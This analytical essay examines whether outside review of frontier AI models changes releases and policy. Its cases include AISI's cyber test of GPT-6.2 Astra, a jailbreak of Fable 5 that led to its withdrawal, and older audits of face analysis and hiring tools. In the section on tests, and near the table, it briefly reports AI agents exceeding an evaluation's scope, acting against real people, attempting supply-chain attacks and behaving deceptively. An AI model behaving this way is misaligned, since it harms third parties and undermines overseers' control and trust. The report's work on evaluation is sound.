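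AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, ending on 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. There is no public record of OpenAI changing the release terms because of the test. By launch, OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results supported that rating. OpenAI may have seen the results before the launch and used them in its decision, but neither organisation has published evidence of this.

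OpenAI applies the Critical rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The company first said in August that the original Astra might qualify. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that internal evaluations led OpenAI to expand its safety testing and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI gave Astra the rating in September, and this required additional safeguards before release, according to SecurityWeek. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

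OpenAI's own testing therefore led to the decisions that slowed Astra, months before AISI published anything about Zero Energy. AISI's test is best understood as confirmation, for people outside the company, that the rating was justified. OpenAI could not credibly have provided that alone. The clearest public response came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

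### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The most severe consequence for a developer began with a report from another company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 to a few partners working on cyber defence. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

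Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. That evening the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

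All four effects followed within three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported that the government let selected American organisations return to Mythos on 26 June, when the Commerce Secretary wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

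Anthropic also changed its policies. It promised government testers expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, with help from its technical staff. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Some of this extended work already under way, so the withdrawal cannot have been the only cause.

The case shows that an outside finding can have drastic effects. It is weaker evidence that submitting a model for review can, because the invited tests before launch did not prevent the release. Amazon's researchers got results because their company could reach senior officials, who had the legal power to act. An academic who found the same fault would probably have reported it to Anthropic and waited for a response.

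The response may also have been disproportionate. The government had feared that hostile actors would get around the safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too. The company has an interest in saying so, but the quick restoration of access fits its account. Anthropic says the official letter gave no specific details, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

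Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could learn the technique. The scale would let a developer predict which findings might lead to a withdrawal, and it would give officials a reason they could state in public. It would apply to the companies drafting it, so government testers should have a say in the scores.

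### Restrictions that came before any finding

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners later that month, although nobody had announced a fault in the model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had requested the limit, and that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand.

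Federal agencies evaluated the model during the limited release. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026). The evaluation therefore affected when the public got the model, but the agencies published no finding that explains the restriction. OpenAI wrote that it would keep testing during the preview, so users may have gained a safer product, but they cannot tell whether the agencies contributed to it.

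### When the test itself caused harm

A failed test in the summer of 2026 changed how outsiders test models. According to OpenAI, AISI told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software or suppliers that the target relies on).

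OpenAI promised clearer rules for monitoring and stopping such tests and for reporting incidents. It also said it would bring national institutes, evaluators and rival companies together to improve shared practices. AISI made its own testing environment more secure, and in October it described the changes and the work that remained. These policy changes followed directly from an outside finding, but they mainly made testing safer and did not oblige OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the models.

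### No documented case of a reviewer stopping a release

As of December 2026, there is no documented case of a developer abandoning a release, or a government forbidding one, because an invited outside reviewer found a fault in the model beforehand. The closest case is Fable 5, which was already public when the government acted.

| Trigger | Fault fixed | Effect on release | Company policy | Consequence from outside |
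|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes' safeguard tests, 2025 | Yes, according to the developers | None reported | None reported | None |
| Amazon's report on Fable 5, June 2026 | New filter | Withdrawn for nearly three weeks after launch | More government access; faster response to reports | Export controls |
| White House request on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None published | Limited to approved partners until 9 July | None reported | Informal request |
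| AISI's testing incident, July 2026 | None reported | None reported | Promise of stricter rules for outside tests | None |
| OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None reported | Cancelled | None reported | None |
| AISI's cyber test, November 2026 | The test measured an ability | No documented change | No documented change | None |

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because its own internal testing raised safety concerns, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, gives deceptive behaviour as the reason.

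News of the cancellation broke at about the same time as an AISI post about GPT-6 Astra. AISI had found that this earlier model attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. The finding may have made OpenAI's staff more cautious about the successor, but no public evidence connects the two.

Outside reviewers may have influenced launches even though no case is documented. A developer that postpones a launch after a bad review can blame product quality or say nothing, and one that fixes the fault in time doesn't need to postpone. But the lack of cases may also reflect how little time and authority reviewers have. Those who get a model a week before launch can seldom finish early enough to change the date, and most have no authority to ask for more time. OpenAI's own testers had the model for longer and worked for the people who could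 cancel it.

### The face analysis re-audit

The best measured evidence that publicity changes developers' products comes from older work on much simpler systems. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. They named the companies and reported that the software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

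Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, more than a year after the original measurements. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
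| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

The average error of the three companies named in the first audit fell from 30% to about 8%. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, averaged 27% in 2018, close to where the named companies had started. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have had lower error, so the comparison suggests that the first audit made a difference.

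This comparison falls short of proof because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They might have started at 45% and improved greatly without being named. The researchers also did not choose at random which companies to name, and five companies are too few to rule out other differences between them. Microsoft, for example, may have had a better team and a new version already in development.

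The named companies also knew which benchmark they had done badly on, so they could have improved their results on similar photographs by more than they improved the software in ordinary use. Testing on a new, hidden set of photographs would have helped show whether they had. Even so, a drop from 34.5% to 4.1% is hard to explain without a real change to the product.

Larger policy changes came in June 2020, when IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. The audits had given campaigners strong evidence, but the companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and those protests were probably the immediate cause.

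### New York City's hiring law

A legally required audit may achieve less than an uninvited one that is well publicized. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law does not require the employer to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit, and fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

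In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer makes that assessment first. Some of the 373 may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that a manager's involvement meant the law did not cover theirs. An employer could also have commissioned an audit, seen a bad result and then concluded that the law did not apply. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer complied with the law.

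State auditors later found that the city had done little to resolve the uncertainty. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about automated employment decision tools did not reach the department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

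Relying on complaints works when victims can see the problem, but a rejected job applicant seldom knows that software ranked the applications, let alone that the employer should have published an audit. A law on frontier models would have the same weakness if it let developers decide whether their models were covered and relied on the public to object. Inspectors would need to choose for themselves some developers that had submitted nothing and check why.

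### Why the effect of review is hard to measure

The public may never learn of a successful review, because the developer can fix a reported fault before launch. The British work on OpenAI's safeguards began in May 2025, but OpenAI did not describe it in detail until September. Confidentiality agreements may keep other findings secret permanently. A count of published findings would therefore miss much of what review achieves. Relying on companies' success stories instead would leave out the findings they ignored.

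Developers may also change what they do before a review begins. A company that expects outsiders to test its safeguards has a reason to test them more thoroughly itself. If the reviewer then finds few problems, the developer may have already fixed them because it expected the review, or the reviewer's test may have been weak.

Comparing developers that submit models with those that don't can also mislead, because careful developers may be the ones that submit. Suppose careful developers' models have two serious faults each and careless developers' models have six. Only the careful developers submit, and reviewers remove one fault from each model. An observer who later finds one fault in each reviewed model and six in each of the others might credit review with removing five faults per model, when it removed one.

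Several causes often act at once, too. Anthropic's new commitments of June 2026 followed a report from Amazon, a government ban and weeks of talks about an executive order. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have promised if one of these had not happened.

The Gujarat experiment avoided such problems by changing the rules for a random half of the factories. Nobody has done the same with reviews of frontier models, and it would be hard with so few leading developers. An institute could instead randomise within companies. If it lacked the staff to test every minor model update, it could draw lots to choose which updates to test in depth, then compare the faults users reported in each group after release.

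A reviewer could also hold back a random half of its minor findings for a month and see how many the developer fixed without being told. That would show how much the reports add to the developer's own work. Holding back a serious fault would be wrong, so the results would cover only minor ones.

A simpler improvement would be a register of findings. For each finding, the reviewer would record the date it was reported, its severity and the developer's response, and publish the entry once the fault was fixed or a deadline had passed. The register would show what proportion of findings led to no action, though not what caused each fix.

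### The charge of unearned credibility

Critics argue that submitting a model for review can do harm by making the developer look accountable when it is not. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed, Ojewale and colleagues (2024) examined audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, regulators, and law and consulting firms. They found that only some of these audits led to accountability. In their analysis, an audit's success depends on its design and the institutions around it as well as on the quality of its measurements.

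The cases above fit this finding, though the study and the face analysis re-audit are not fully independent because Raji worked on both. The face analysis audit named companies publicly and attracted press attention. Amazon's report reached officials who could act. A law required New York's audits, but an employer could avoid publishing one, and the city rarely checked.

Developers can use outside testing in their own defence, as Anthropic did in its statement of 12 June. The company argued against the withdrawal by citing the thousands of hours that the US government, AISI and others had spent testing Fable's safeguards. This was relevant because the testing had found no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic chose how to describe the results, and readers could not examine the testers' reports. Anthropic, which benefited from the praise, was also the source of the later statement that CAISI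 considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The more often a reviewer passes unsafe models, the less a favourable review should reassure anyone. Suppose half of all models are safe, and a lenient reviewer passes 90% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. A model that passes then has a 53% chance of being safe (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40)), only slightly above the 50% chance before the review. If the reviewer passed only 10% of unsafe models, the figure would be 90%. A customer who gives both reviews the same weight gives the leniently reviewed developer too much credit.

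Nobody knows these rates for frontier models, and reviewers seldom issue a simple pass or fail. Developers could still provide better evidence by letting reviewers publish how many models they have examined, how many serious faults they found, and what the developers did about them. A favorable review would deserve little weight if the reviewer had never reported a serious fault.

Defenders of voluntary review reply that future rules will need skilled reviewers and developers who are used to giving them access, and that waiting for a law would mean starting with neither. Brundage and colleagues recommend their lowest level of assurance, which they call the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI, along with pilot projects to make the higher levels possible. They also warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. They want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled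 on the one that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

The argument about skills is convincing. AISI learned from the July incident that its testing environment was not secure enough, and it was better to learn this before a law made such tests compulsory for every large developer. Reviewers without those skills can miss problems, as in New York, where the city's own staff missed most of the problems that the state auditors noticed.

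The argument about norms is weaker, because voluntary agreements can create bad habits. If developers get used to week-long testing periods, or to describing reviewers' results themselves, they may ask legislators to adopt these terms as established practice. Anthropic wrote after the Fable episode that strong regulation should put the rules into law and apply them equally to all frontier developers. Legislators who agree should start from what reviewers have said they need, and treat existing contracts as evidence of what developers were willing to accept.
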